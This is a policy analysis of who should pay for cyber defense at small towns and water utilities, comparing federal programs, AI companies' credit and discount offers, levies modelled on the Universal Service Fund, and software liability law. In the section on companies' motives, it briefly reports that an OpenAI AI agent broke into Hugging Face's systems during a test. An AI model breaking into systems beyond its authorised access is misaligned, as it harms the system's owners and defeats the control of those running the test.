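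However, a town needs ordinary precautions even in peacetime. A new password keeps out amateur hackers as well as foreign armies, and nobody expects the Army to lock the town hall at night. This suggests that the federal duty begins where ordinary precautions end, and covers things such as tracking hostile groups and warning their targets. A second objection is that nobody can usually tell, when an intrusion begins, whether a state is behind it. This objection is weaker than it first appears, because countries pay for armies before they know who will attack.

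### One attack, five bills

In July 2026, attackers disrupted a pump at the water treatment plant in Braham, Minnesota, a city of around 1,800 people. Public works crews isolated the system, restored a backup and had the plant running again in about 90 minutes (Noyes, 2026, *America's Water Systems Are Under Attack. We Are Not Ready*). Officials who suspected Iran warned that the attackers might be impersonating Iranian groups, and President Trump said he did not believe Iran was responsible.

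Suppose investigators prove that a foreign state attacked a town like Braham through a controller that a contractor had connected to the internet with the factory password still in place. The five principles give different answers about who should have paid to prevent this.

| Principle | Who pays | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Those who create the risk | The foreign state, which will refuse, and after it the manufacturer and the contractor | The town had ignored the contractor's advice |
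| Those who can prevent it most cheaply | The town, for a controller already installed | The attackers used a hidden flaw that only the manufacturer could fix |
| Those who benefit | The town's water customers | A regional hospital or a military base used the water |
| Those most able to pay | State or federal taxpayers | The town was rich |
| National defense | Federal taxpayers | The attackers were ordinary criminals |

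The town would pay the whole bill under two of the principles and little or nothing under the others. Proof of a foreign state's involvement matters a great deal under the last principle and hardly at all under the first four. If the attackers turned out to be criminals, the water customers would benefit just as much from protection, and changing the password would cost just as little.

Splitting the bill by task resolves much of the conflict. Few people would argue that Washington should change the town's passwords or that the town should gather its own intelligence on Iran. Monitoring is harder to assign because it mainly protects local customers and most towns could buy some of it, but much of the reason to want it at all hours is to defend against a foreign state. More facts about the attack won't settle whether customers or taxpayers should pay for it.

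### Would free defense make towns careless?

People who are protected from a loss may do less to avoid it, which economists call moral hazard. Kunreuther and Heal describe this problem in insurance, where customers who know they will be compensated may become careless if the insurer can't observe them. They also cite work on fire protection by Orszag and Stiglitz, who found that individuals tend to spend less on security when the government spends more.

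For example, suppose the example town already spends $20,000 a year on patching, which reduces the yearly chance of an attack from 15% to 10% and saves the town $25,000 in expected losses. Then a funder subsidizes the monitoring service, which halves the remaining chance. The chance is now 5% with patching and 7.5% without it. Patching now saves the town only $12,500, less than it costs, so the town stops. The funder expected the service to reduce the chance from 10% to 5%, but gets only half of that reduction. Patching would still save the town and everyone else combined $50,000, two and a half times its cost.

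This result assumes that monitoring can partly replace patching. If the two depend on each other, a subsidy can have the opposite effect. An alarm at midnight is useless unless somebody answers it, so a town that receives free monitoring has more reason to keep a technician on call. The smallest bodies also have little effort to withdraw. A utility with five spare hours a week can't cut back much, whereas a county with three analysts could let one go. Moral hazard is therefore a better argument for attaching conditions to help for mid-sized bodies than for refusing to help the smallest.

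Insurers limit the problem by charging deductibles, making customers share the cost, and carrying out inspections. A funder could do the same by covering only part of the price or offering the service only to towns that keep patching their systems. In the example, the $15,000 subsidy would be just enough to get the town to agree to keep patching. But charging a share of the price could drive away the poorest towns, and proving compliance takes up the technician's time.

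Conditions also achieve little if nobody checks them. Larger water systems already have to certify to EPA that they have assessed their risks and prepared emergency plans. In 2024 EPA said that more than 70% of the systems it had inspected since September 2023 were violating basic parts of these requirements, according to the Congressional Research Service. Conditions for small bodies should therefore be few and easy to verify from outside. An internet scan, for example, requires no paperwork from the utility and can show whether a controller is exposed. As another simple test, Noyes suggests requiring all but the smallest systems to prove in an annual drill that they can run by hand for 72 hours. The drill would take staff time, but it would also prepare a town for an attack that its defenses failed to stop.

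### "Shared responsibility" and municipal budgets

American politicians argue about the same questions in terms of levels of government. In 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that shifted more responsibility for cybersecurity to states and municipalities. That September CISA announced a new way of supporting them, which it called "shared responsibility". It would offer access to grants, free vulnerability scans, assessments and regional advisers, and end its funding agreement with the nonprofit that runs MS-ISAC.

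There are good reasons to leave much of the work with states and towns. They control the passwords and know which pumps matter, and a town that expects the federal government to handle everything may neglect the basics. States can also be easier to reach in an emergency. A former chief information officer of Waco, Texas, told Route Fifty that states should give smaller cities "a number to call" and people who will answer.

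Critics of the policy mostly accept this division of labor. Gilligan, whose organization lost federal money, agrees that states should take more responsibility but says some federal support remains essential. Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, argues that hackers working for foreign governments ignore the boundaries between federal, state and local responsibility. According to ASIS's *OT Experts Call For More Controls*, Easterly wants Congress to commit at least $3 billion over several years to state and local cybersecurity grants. Divided equally among the country's 90,000 local governments, that would be about $33,000 each, or seven months of the example utility's budget. The two sides disagree more about the size of the federal share than about whether there should be one.

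ABC News' *Trump blames Minnesota governor, not Iran, for cyberattacks* (2026) reports that Trump blamed Minnesota for the July attacks and called the state "grossly incompetent". Governor Tim Walz replied that this was what modern warfare looks like, and that federal cuts to CISA had left the country exposed. Attackers had reached systems in at least a dozen states, so poor management in Minnesota can't explain much of what happened. Walz's explanation is also incomplete, because the attackers used controllers that local utilities or their contractors had left open to the internet.

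The administration has since moved closer to its critics' position. On August 31 it launched Project Watershed 250, a six-month pilot in Texas that offers water utilities free services from federal and state agencies and private companies, according to FDD's *7 Ways the U.S. Is Trying To Defend Its Water System* (2026). Senators Adam Schiff and Amy Klobuchar have proposed another $300 million a year for water cybersecurity, with priority for smaller and poorer systems.

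Even if that bill passes, Congress may not fund it. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress has already authorized technical help with cybersecurity for water systems of every size, and grants for advanced technology, but has not specified funding for either. Attempts to impose duties have also had little success. In March 2023 the EPA told states to check the security of water plants' control systems during routine inspections, but opponents challenged the order in court and the EPA withdrew it that October. Risk assessments remain voluntary for systems that serve 3,300 people or fewer.

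## What have technology companies given so far, and on what terms?

AI companies began offering voluntary help while grants for water systems were still waiting for Congress to fund them. Most of this help is usage credits (prepaid or donated use of a company's models, valued at list price) or discounts on the company's own products. The largest headline figure is OpenAI's $1 billion. But a town with one technician gets very different value from a dollar of credits, a dollar of discounts and a dollar's worth of an engineer's time.

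### OpenAI's $1 billion

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, lets approved organizations use its models for cyber defense through a service called Daybreak. On September 3, 2026, it launched Daybreak for Frontline Defenders, the program through which it is providing its $1 billion commitment in subsidized access, training and support. OpenAI wants recipients to use the full amount within six months, by early March 2027. The program gives priority to water and wastewater systems, electric grid operators, state and local governments, community and regional banks, nonprofits, and the people who maintain open-source software.

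The company had made a much smaller offer of up to $1 million in free credits, Daybreak access and technical help to the states and utilities affected by the July attacks on water systems. More than 100 systems were targeted, so the offer came to less than $10,000 per system.

Organizations apply for the new credits by filling in a form about what they protect and how the credits would help. OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* warns that applying does not guarantee eligibility or funding, and it does not promise a timeline.

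By early December, halfway through the six months, no public figure showed how much of the $1 billion had been used, or by whom. The announcement's figure of 2,000 organizations covers those that were using Daybreak before the program began, including cybersecurity companies, defense organizations and law enforcement. The utilities that attended a meeting with OpenAI that week serve more than half of the US population, but Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* points out that this only measures attendance. OpenAI also hasn't said how many bodies are in its pilot with MS-ISAC.

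Small public bodies couldn't use up the money in six months even if all of them applied. Using it up would take a million utilities like the one in the example, about seven times the number of local governments and community water systems in the country combined. Unless training and support make up most of the total, most of the credits will go to bigger users or go unused. Some may go abroad, since OpenAI offered Daybreak to Ukraine's government in September, but it is unclear whether that offer counts toward the billion.

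It also matters whether "subsidized" means free or discounted. A town needs no money to use free credits, but if OpenAI counts half-price sales toward its total, customers would have to spend $1 billion of their own to receive $1 billion in subsidies. The application form is for "access credits", which suggests that at least some use will be free.

### Anthropic's credits and engineers

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, started earlier and on a smaller scale. In June 2026 it set aside up to $15 million in credits for state, local, tribal and territorial governments. Smaller governments can apply for up to $100,000 each, according to StateScoop's *Anthropic launches $15M cyber defense program*, and there may be places for large local bodies such as water and transit authorities. Participants join in groups and get ready-made workflows and weekly training from Anthropic's technical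 staff. The credits cover only publicly available models. (GovTech's *Anthropic Offers States $100K in Credits to Test Mythos* (2026) names a restricted model in its headline, but StateScoop reports that Anthropic runs access to that model as a separate program.)

If every recipient got the full $100,000, the money would cover 150 recipients, or one for every 600 local governments. GovTech also reports that Anthropic capped the group at 100 members.

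California and Texas were the first states to join. By October more than half of the states were involved, but it isn't clear how deeply. CyberScoop's *Anthropic rolls out program for ‘long-term commitment’ to secure critical infrastructure* (2026) reports that Anthropic had "offered" the states models and support, while Constantin's *Anthropic Cyber Mission enlists CrowdStrike, Hitachi to defend grids* (2026) says Anthropic had given them both. Later that month Anthropic wrote that the states had "participated", along with some of the largest localities and infrastructure operators. It did not give the number of small towns or the total credits used.

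The company's Critical Infrastructure Defense Program, launched in October, instead supplies models, on-site engineers and threat research to companies that already protect operational technology. The eleven founding partners include consultancies such as Deloitte, security firms such as Dragos and Nozomi Networks, and equipment makers such as Rockwell Automation. A town doesn't apply, and benefits only if one of its suppliers takes part and passes on the help. The program could therefore reach utilities that would never apply for help themselves. It could also bring AI to the people who hold the source code, since Rockwell is one of the four manufacturers that dominate Mehta's count of advisories.

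A town may still have to pay for Anthropic's help. *Anthropic's plan to protect critical infrastructure* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the company did not say whether partners would get the models free or who would cover the computing costs. Sabin adds that nobody has explained how partners will test fixes without disrupting a plant. Anthropic is starting with a small group of partners to learn what works, and it concedes that critical infrastructure is "hard to defend in many ways that AI cannot fix".

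On the same day, Anthropic began offering free scans of open-source software, which is part of many products that towns buy. No human checks the reports before they reach the software's maintainers, who have to identify the false alarms themselves. Constantin reports that Anthropic caps its liability for the service at $1,000.

### Discounts for governments

Both companies also sell AI to public bodies at reduced prices. The agreements cover any office work, including security.

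OpenAI has an agreement with the General Services Administration (GSA), the federal government's purchasing agency, and has extended it to every state, local and tribal government. According to OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026), from October 2026 through December 2028 public bodies pay half price for usage and no license fee, which is normally $15 per user a month. The ordinary tier of Daybreak is also half price, but the specialized models are full price.

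Anthropic gives governments 40% off under its own agreement with GSA, which it extended to state and local bodies on October 27. Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026) sets no minimum spend, gives no end date, and includes an estimate that the discounts will save the government $1 billion. To save that much at 40% off, governments would have to use $2.5 billion worth of Claude at list price and pay Anthropic $1.5 billion. The estimate is therefore mostly a forecast of sales, and is very different from OpenAI's $1 billion.

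Since July, California's state departments have been able to buy Claude at half price, and cities and counties get the same terms, along with free training and setup help, according to the California Department of Technology's *California expands AI access across state government through Anthropic partnership* (2026). OpenAI followed with its own California deal on December 4. *OpenAI follows Anthropic with a discounted ChatGPT deal for California* (Constantin, 2026) gives the terms as no fee per user and half-price usage. OpenAI had been offering the same prices to every American town since October, so the new agreement may make buying easier but doesn't seem to lower the price.

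The example utility's budget already includes the half price, which leaves nearly the whole bill in place.

### What a credit is worth

The discounts make it possible to estimate what donated credits are really worth. Suppose the example utility received Anthropic's maximum of $100,000 in credits and had one year to use them.

| Measure | Amount |
|---|---|
| Headline value of the credits | $100,000 |
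| Models the utility would actually use in a year, at list price | $2,000 |
| What it would have paid for that use with the 40% discount | $1,200 |
| Cost to the company of running the models (assumption: 30% of list price) | $600 |

The gift saves the utility $1,200, a little over 1% of its $100,000 headline value. A large county with its own programmers might use all the credits, which would save it $60,000. Credits are therefore worth most to public bodies that already have people to use them.

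The cost to the giver is harder to estimate, because AI companies don't usually publish what it costs to run their models. OpenAI has agreed to sell at half price for 27 months. Unless it is willing to lose money to win customers, this suggests that the computing costs it less than half the list price. In that case, $1 billion of credits would cost OpenAI less than $500 million even if recipients used every dollar. If a company is short of chips, though, each donated hour of computing is one it could have sold, and the cost may be close to the list price.

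An engineer's time differs from credits because the company has to pay the engineer's salary whatever list price it puts on the help, and each hour the engineer spends on a repair saves the town's technician an hour. We would learn more about a program if it reported hours of hands-on help per town rather than only the value of its credits.

The deadline also affects how much the money can buy. If prices fall 47% a quarter, as Roodman and Bye estimate, work costing $1 billion in September would cost about $280 million in March. OpenAI is hurrying because it expects AI-driven attacks to spread within months, and it describes a "defender's window" that is closing. That is a good reason to fix urgent flaws quickly, but a much weaker reason to set a deadline for spending the whole sum.

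### Microsoft's rural hospitals

Microsoft's program for rural hospitals has the longest record, having run since June 2024. Microsoft set it up with the White House, the American Hospital Association (AHA) and the National Rural Health Association. The hospitals include private nonprofits as well as public bodies, but most have the same shortage of money and staff.

Microsoft (2024) offered discounts of up to 75% to independent hospitals in two federal categories of small rural hospital. Other rural hospitals could get new licenses for its leading security suite free for one year. Hospitals in both groups could also get a free security assessment from an outside firm, staff training, and one more year of support for Windows 10, which Microsoft was retiring.

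About 550 hospitals, roughly a third of the country's rural hospitals, had enrolled by February 2025, and AHA's *Microsoft Plan to Help Rural Care Facilities Improve Cybersecurity Gains Traction* (2025) reports more than 700 by July. The free programs for water utilities reached a far smaller share of utilities. Hospital associations probably helped with enrollment, as industry associations did with the training for utilities. Hospitals also had a simpler reason to join, since many were already paying for Microsoft's products and could now pay less. Microsoft (2025) counted more than 385 hospitals that had saved 60% to 75% on common products.

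Fewer hospitals took part in assessments than signed up for the program. TechTarget's *Participation in rural hospital cybersecurity program grows* reports that more than 375 were taking part in February 2025, and that Microsoft had results from 250. About 1,000 people had taken the training, an average of fewer than two per enrolled hospital.

The assessments found that hospitals struggled with basic measures, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login and dividing their networks into parts. Only 29% adequately separated administrators' accounts from everyday ones. Microsoft estimated that a hospital with about 50 beds would need $30,000 to $40,000 to fix its most serious risks, and that the roughly 1,000 independent rural hospitals would together need $40 million to $45 million. That total is less than 5% of OpenAI's headline figure, but the hospitals would need much of it in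 cash to pay for labor.

Microsoft said that one round of repairs would not be enough and called on policymakers and the industry to help with the rest. The program's headline figures cover hospitals enrolled, staff trained and money saved, but not how many of the flaws were repaired.

### The terms side by side

The cost estimates below assume that each AI company's discounted government price covers its computing costs.

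| Program | Value at list price | Likely cost to the giver | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Daybreak for Frontline Defenders | $1 billion, including training and support | Under $500 million if it were all credits; more if much of it is staff time | Six months (target) |
| OpenAI: offer after the water attacks | Up to $1 million | Under $500,000, plus staff time | Not reported |
| Anthropic: state and local program | Up to $15 million | Under $9 million, plus staff time | From June 2026; expiry of credits not reported |
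| Anthropic: Critical Infrastructure Defense Program | Not reported | Engineers' time, and computing if the models are free | From October 2026; no end date reported |
| OpenAI: government discount | 50% of usage and $15 per user a month | Only sales it would have made at full price | October 2026 to December 2028 |
| Anthropic: government discount | 40% of usage | Only sales it would have made at a higher price | From October 2026; no end date announced |
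| Anthropic: California discount | 50% of usage | As above, plus training and set-up help | From July 2026; end not reported |
| Microsoft: rural hospitals | Up to 75% off, or one free year of the security suite | Mainly assessments and training, since another software license costs little to supply | From June 2024; free suite for one year |

| Program | Who can get it | Human help | Data terms | What happens when it ends |
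|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Daybreak for Frontline Defenders | Essential services, governments, small banks, nonprofits, open-source maintainers | Training and technical support | Not reported | Governments can buy the ordinary tier at half price until the end of 2028 |
| OpenAI: offer after the water attacks | Affected states and utilities | Technical help | Not reported | As above for public bodies |
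| Anthropic: state and local program | State, local, tribal and territorial governments | Weekly training and support | Not reported | They can buy at 40% off, or 50% in California |
| Anthropic: Critical Infrastructure Defense Program | Security firms and equipment makers | On-site engineers | Not reported | Not reported |
| OpenAI: government discount | All levels of government | Onboarding and webinars | No training of models on ChatGPT Enterprise customers' data | Full price and license fee, unless renewed |
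| Anthropic: government discount | All levels of government | Help with adoption, promised within weeks | One version has federal clearance for sensitive unclassified work | Full price |
| Anthropic: California discount | State departments, cities and counties | Free training and set-up help | Not reported | The 40% discount, if it still exists |
| Microsoft: rural hospitals | Rural hospitals | Assessments and training | Not reported | Hospitals pay for the suite or replace it |

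Data terms matter more here than in most software contracts because a model that has searched a town's network can produce a list of confirmed flaws, which an attacker would want. A company's promise not to train on the list removes one risk, but the town also needs to know how long the company will keep the list, who can read it, and whether the company will delete it when the program ends. A town clerk is unlikely to negotiate these terms, but a state that buys for all its towns could.

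Project Watershed 250 in Texas and a pilot that offers free support to rural hospitals in South Carolina will each last six months. Muoio (2026), in *South Carolina's rural hospitals receive free cyber support under pilot program*, reports that the pilot's organizers also want to evaluate the tools for use nationwide. Six months is long enough for that evaluation, but the example technician would need longer to repair 40 flaws.

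### Company claims and outside evidence

Anthropic said in June that one state's security team had used its products to find more than 40 vulnerabilities within hours. In October it said a state's chief information officer had credited Claude with cutting the response to a ransomware attack from the usual two or three days to eight minutes. It also said a federal team had used one of its strongest models to find and patch a flaw in a critical system in about two days, after human testers had missed it the month before.

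These results are plausible, because finding flaws and reading logs are what models do best. But Anthropic chose the examples, didn't name the agencies, and didn't say how many cases went badly. The users were also state and federal teams with security staff. The ransomware case may be more relevant to small bodies, although much depends on whether the eight minutes covered detecting the attack, containing it or restoring the systems.

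OpenAI's best evidence is its account of the teams that fixed flaws while their water systems kept running. Its claims about tax forms and public-health reviews are about office work.

There is almost no outside evidence about the programs' results. Journalists have checked the programs' terms and pointed out gaps. Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks*, for example, notes that many of these organizations also need more workers who understand the physical systems. Project Glasswing, an earlier Anthropic program, gave vetted organizations the company's strongest models. Anthropic (2026) says that partners found many vulnerabilities but that the risk has not yet fallen enough.

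Better evidence wouldn't be hard to collect. A company could report how many small public bodies took part, how many confirmed flaws they fixed within 90 days, and how many were still using the tools a year later. If more towns apply than a program can take, it could choose by lottery and compare the winners with the rest. Without a comparison, the results will look too good, because the towns that apply are likely to be those with someone on staff who cares about security.

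### How far should towns rely on gifts?

The best argument for voluntary giving is speed. OpenAI announced its billion about two months after the July attacks, with no bill or rulemaking. A program that Congress designed might arrive after the attacks it was meant to stop. Companies can also lend engineers who know the models' strengths and weaknesses, and whom no small town could hire.

But companies that help voluntarily can also stop. Even Glasswing's partners, about 200 vetted organizations that include Apple and Microsoft, lost access to two of Anthropic's strongest models on June 12, according to Cyber Security News. The outage was temporary, and by October Anthropic (2026) was offering approved security teams a newer version of the restricted model. In the meantime, a large company could fall back on its own staff, while a town that relied on a donated tool for monitoring might have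 none. The think tank CSIS, in *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, wants Congress to appropriate money for vulnerable sectors, including local utilities. Appropriations can also lapse, but Congress has to decide on them in public, and towns have representatives there.

Voluntary programs also tend to reach the bodies that need them least, because someone has to hear of the offer, fill in the form, attend the weekly training and act on the results. Companies could correct for this by reserving places for towns with no security staff, or by giving the credits to a state that sends its own technicians. Anthropic's work through equipment makers partly avoids this problem, because a manufacturer can fix a controller's software without waiting for every town to apply.

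The companies have motives besides public spirit. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) notes that OpenAI made its pledge after one of its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an open-source platform, during a test in July. It adds that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public. Free credits also teach staff to use one company's products, and the discounts keep their employers as customers afterwards. ERP Today's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing into Critical Infrastructure* describes Glasswing as a "moat", meaning something that keeps customers from switching to a competitor. That is a trade publication's opinion about large companies, but the same incentive exists with governments.

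A patch is just as useful when the company providing it has mixed motives, and a company that hopes for a long-term customer has good reason to make its tools work. But those motives affect who gets the most attention. A state government might spend millions of dollars a year on AI, while the example utility would spend $1,000. A company that gives in order to build a market will send its engineers to the state first, and may never have a commercial reason to send one to the utility.

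## Could AI and software companies be obliged to pay?

A company that donates credits can stop within months. Lawmakers who want steadier support could make it a legal obligation, which could take four forms.

| Legal form | Who pays | What sets the sum | Who receives it | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to supply defensive AI free or at cost | AI companies above a certain size | The law fixes an amount of use, not of money | Small public bodies, as access to models | A regulator, through fines |
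| Levy | Every company that sells AI or software in the country | A percentage of revenue | A fund that buys services or staff time | The agency that runs the fund |
| Liability | The maker of an insecure product, or of a model that an attacker misused | The harm that a court finds, or a fine | The victim, or the treasury if it is a fine | Courts and regulators |
| Conditions on government contracts or model release | Companies that want the contract or the approval | Negotiation | Whoever the conditions name | The agency that signs the contract or approves the release |

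Only the levy reliably produces cash before an attack, when a utility needs it to pay someone for repairs.

### Free tools by law

Under a duty to supply, each large AI company would have to give small public bodies a set amount of free use of its defensive models. The companies could easily afford it. The example utility's use of the models comes to $2,000 a year at list price. If all 45,000 small water systems used that much, the total would be $90 million a year, or about $27 million in computing costs if computing costs 30% of the list price. But each utility would save only the $1,000 a year it pays now, after the discount. Repairs for the same systems would still cost up to $1.1 billion a year.

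A company could also obey such a law by handing out logins without any support. Lawmakers would have to specify hours of support as well, and support costs much more than computing. To enforce supply "at cost", a regulator would have to inspect the company's books to learn what the models cost to run, but this would save the utility perhaps only $400 a year.

An American company would probably argue in court that the government was taking its property without compensation, which the Fifth Amendment forbids. Telephone law avoids that dispute because a levy reimburses carriers for the discounts they have to give schools and libraries. A duty to supply cyber defense may therefore need a levy to reimburse the companies.

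No bill in Congress appears to require AI companies to pay for the cyber defense of public bodies. The closest existing law is the EU's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024, which will require makers of software and connected devices to provide free security updates.

### The levy on telephone companies

The United States already charges telephone companies a levy of this kind. In 1996 Congress required every carrier that offers interstate service to contribute to what is now the Universal Service Fund. The fund subsidizes rural networks, phone and internet service for low-income people, and connections for schools, libraries and rural health providers. It takes in about $9 billion a year, according to *Fifth Circuit Rules the FCC Lacked Authority to Create USAC* (Lide and Stokes, 2026).

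The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sets the rate every quarter. A nonprofit, the Universal Service Administrative Company (USAC), first estimates what the programs will cost and how much revenue the carriers expect. The FCC's *Proposed Third Quarter 2026 Universal Service Contribution Factor* (2026) shows the arithmetic. The programs needed $2.003 billion for the quarter, and the carriers expected $7.222 billion in interstate and international revenue. The FCC subtracted the $2.003 billion from that revenue, so that carriers wouldn't pay the levy on money they had collected for the levy. It then took off 1% for bills that nobody pays:

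$2.003 billion ÷ (($7.222 billion − $2.003 billion) × 0.99) = 38.8%

Carriers may add the charge to their customers' bills, and most do, according to Lide and Stokes. They may not add more than the official rate. A customer with $10 of interstate calls in that quarter could therefore pay up to $3.88 extra. Carriers that pay late owe interest and collection costs, and the FCC can take further action against them.

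The Universal Service Fund's contribution rate was 25.2% at the start of 2022 and will reach a record 48.3% in early 2027, according to *USF Contribution Factor to Hit Record 48.3% in First Quarter of 2027* (Neenan, 2026). Carriers pay only on voice revenue, but the fund now supports broadband much more than voice (Broadband Breakfast, *Universal Service Fund Contribution Factor Projected at 37.6% in 2026*, 2025). Applying the levy to more kinds of revenue would lower the rate. If it had applied to twice as much revenue in the third quarter of 2026, the same costs would have required a rate of about 16%.

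An AI levy could have the same problem if Congress defined AI revenue narrowly. A company that includes its model in an office suite, or pays for it with advertising, could report very little revenue from AI. A charge on all software and cloud sales would be harder to avoid and could have a lower rate.

No bill in Congress appears to charge AI companies for local cyber defense. *USF Reform Could Put Hyperscalers, Data Centers on the Hook* (Keith, 2026) reports the nearest proposal: former FCC officials and broadband advocates have suggested that cloud providers and hyperscalers, the companies with the largest data centers, should also contribute to the telephone fund. But that money would go to broadband.

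### What the courts allow

Congress can let an agency set the rate of a levy. Consumers' Research, an advocacy group, argued that the telephone charge was a tax and that Congress had to set a numerical limit, such as a cap or a fixed rate. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court rejected that argument 6–3. Congress had told the FCC to collect what was "sufficient" for the programs, and the majority read that word as both a minimum and a maximum. It could do so because Congress had also specified whom the fund should help and limited that help to services that are essential, affordable and widely used.

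An AI levy would probably survive the same challenge if Congress were equally specific. The ruling also shows why the existing fund can't simply pay for water plants. The law names schools, libraries and rural hospitals as recipients, but not utilities or town halls.

Consumers' Research then won a separate case about the fund's administrator, USAC. In October, Judge Clement (2026) wrote for the Fifth Circuit appeals court in *Consumers' Research v. Federal Communications Commission* that the FCC had created USAC without the specific permission from Congress that federal law requires for such a corporation. The court threw out the 38.1% rate for the last quarter of 2025. On November 30 the FCC asked all 17 of the court's judges to rehear the case. It warned that the ruling could disrupt the fund immediately, according to Neenan (2026) in *FCC, Others Appeal Fifth Circuit Ruling Against USF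 Administrator*. A new levy could avoid this problem if Congress named the administrator in the law.

### Cyber defense from phone bills

The telephone levy already pays for some cyber defense. In 2024 the FCC set aside $200 million of unused money from the levy for a three-year Schools and Libraries Cybersecurity Pilot. The pilot drew 2,734 applications totaling $3.7 billion, more than 18 times its budget, according to THE Journal's *FCC Reports Strong Interest in Schools and Libraries Cybersecurity Pilot Program* (2024). THE Journal's *FCC Cybersecurity Pilot Participants Selected* (2025) lists 645 schools and districts, 50 libraries and 12 consortia as the selected participants.

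Participants may buy four kinds of service. Harrington, in *FCC Releases Complete Cybersecurity Pilot Dataset, Issues First Funding Commitments*, gives the amounts they requested.

| Permitted service | Amount requested | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring, detection and response | $68.6 million | 43.5% |
| Identity protection and safer logins | $40.3 million | 25.6% |
| Security software on computers and other devices | $28.8 million | 18.3% |
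| Advanced firewalls | $19.8 million | 12.6% |

The 614 participants requested a total of $157.6 million. That left $42 million unrequested, even though the program had turned away about three-quarters of its applicants. One reason may be that the FCC's rules require participants to pay part of the cost themselves (FCC, 2024).

The pilot was also slow. Applications closed on November 1, 2024, and the first awards came on December 17, 2025, more than 13 months later. Harrington's *Second Wave of E-rate Cyber Pilot Decisions* reports that the program had committed $28.1 million, 14% of its budget, by the end of January 2026. These commitments are promises to pay for services, and they don't show whether the schools suffered fewer break-ins.

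Urban applicants asked for about $314,000 on average and rural ones for $96,000. The 19 largest districts, each with at least 50,000 students, asked for a quarter of the money, while the 286 applicants with fewer than 2,500 students asked for 9%. But the program may not favor large districts per student, because the largest asked for at most $41 per student and the smallest applicants for at least $20. The limits on what the money can buy may be a bigger drawback for small schools, because none of the four permitted services covers an ordinary technician's time.

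### What a 1% levy would raise

Suppose the companies selling AI models take in $100 billion a year, which is the right order of magnitude for late 2026, and half of it comes from American customers. The Universal Service Fund spends about 3% of its money on administration, and an AI fund might spend the same share.

| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| AI sales to American customers (assumption) | $50 billion |
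| Levy at 1% | $500 million |
| After 1% of the bills go unpaid | $495 million |
| After 3% for administration | $480 million |

If automated patching cut the work to 75 hours per utility, $480 million would pay for repairs at all 45,000 small water systems and leave about $140 million for schools, hospitals and town halls. Without automation, it would pay for repairs at 20,000 systems, and covering all of them would take a rate of about 2.25%. If each utility needed the example utility's full budget, $480 million would cover only about 8,400 utilities. That amount is less than half of what OpenAI has promised, but it would be paid in cash every year.

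The yield depends on sales, and the sales figure used here is an assumption. With a fixed percentage, towns would receive less if falling AI prices reduced the companies' revenue. Congress could instead copy the telephone formula, which adjusts the rate to raise what the programs need. Companies would then bear the risk of falling revenue, and the rate could rise as it has for telephone carriers.

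### The data center bill

Congress has come closer to making AI companies pay for a different cost, the power lines and substations that utilities build for data centers. On September 16, 2026, the House passed the Ratepayer Protection Act by 417 votes to 3. The bill would require states to consider making the largest data centers pay for these upgrades, but states could decide against it. They would have a year to start their review and two years to finish it. The Senate blocked the bill on September 30, when 57 senators voted to take it up, three fewer than it needed (Roll Call, *Voluntary ratepayer protection bill blocked in Senate again*, 2026).

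The vote doesn't show that the Senate wants to spare AI companies. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, called the bill "toothless". The Democrats' alternative, the GRID Savings Act, would require large data centers to pay the full cost of their upgrades, according to KSL's *Senate blocks bill to address data center costs*. Republicans accused Democrats of blocking a popular bill before an election.

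The Center for Data Innovation's *Ratepayer Protection Act Should Apply to All Large Electricity Users* objects that the bill would not apply to a steel mill that used 100 megawatts, even though the mill would strain the grid just as much as a data center of that size. AI companies could make the same objection to a levy that left out ordinary software firms, whose products attackers break into.

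Charging data centers for grid upgrades is a precedent for the principle that those who create a cost should pay it, but the method of setting the sum wouldn't work for cyberattacks. A power company knows which data center needs a new substation and what the substation costs, and it can add the amount to a bill it already sends. But nobody can measure how much one AI model added to the danger at a water plant, where the harm happens only if a criminal decides to attack. The AI company also isn't the plant's customer, and it would be paying to protect somebody else, while a data center uses the substation it pays for.

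### Liability for insecure software

A lawsuit is a poor source of money for a town. Suppose, as before, that a town has a 10% chance each year of an attack that would cost it $500,000, and that it could prove the manufacturer was at fault in one attack out of five. It would recover an average of $10,000 a year before legal fees, and the money would come long after the attack. But a manufacturer with 1,000 such customers would expect to pay $10 million a year unless it made its controllers safer. Liability helps towns mainly by giving manufacturers this reason to make safer controllers, which leaves the technician with fewer flaws to fix.

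American towns can rarely sue software companies, because software licenses usually exclude liability and courts often dismiss negligence claims when the loss is only financial. The Biden administration's 2023 National Cybersecurity Strategy called for a law that would stop software companies from excluding liability by contract, but would protect those that follow secure practices. Congress did not pass such a law during that administration.

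The European Union has gone further, with two laws adopted in 2024. One, the Cyber Resilience Act, will require manufacturers to sell products with secure default settings and to fix vulnerabilities for a support period that normally lasts at least five years. Regulators will be able to fine them up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. From September 11, 2026, manufacturers must report flaws that attackers are already exploiting, with a first warning due within 24 hours. Most other duties apply from December 11, 2027. They generally won't cover products already on the market by then, so a utility with old controllers will gain little until it replaces them.

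The other law, the revised Product Liability Directive, concerns compensation. Member states have until December 9, 2026, to put it into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. Software, including AI, counts as a product, and a missing security update can be a defect. Victims have to prove the defect, their harm and the link between the two, but not negligence. The manufacturer can't reduce what it owes a victim because a hacker also contributed to the harm.

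However, only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for harms such as injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data. A resident who fell ill from contaminated water could sue the maker of a defective controller, but the utility couldn't use the directive to recover its clean-up costs. Fines under the Cyber Resilience Act don't go to the utility either.

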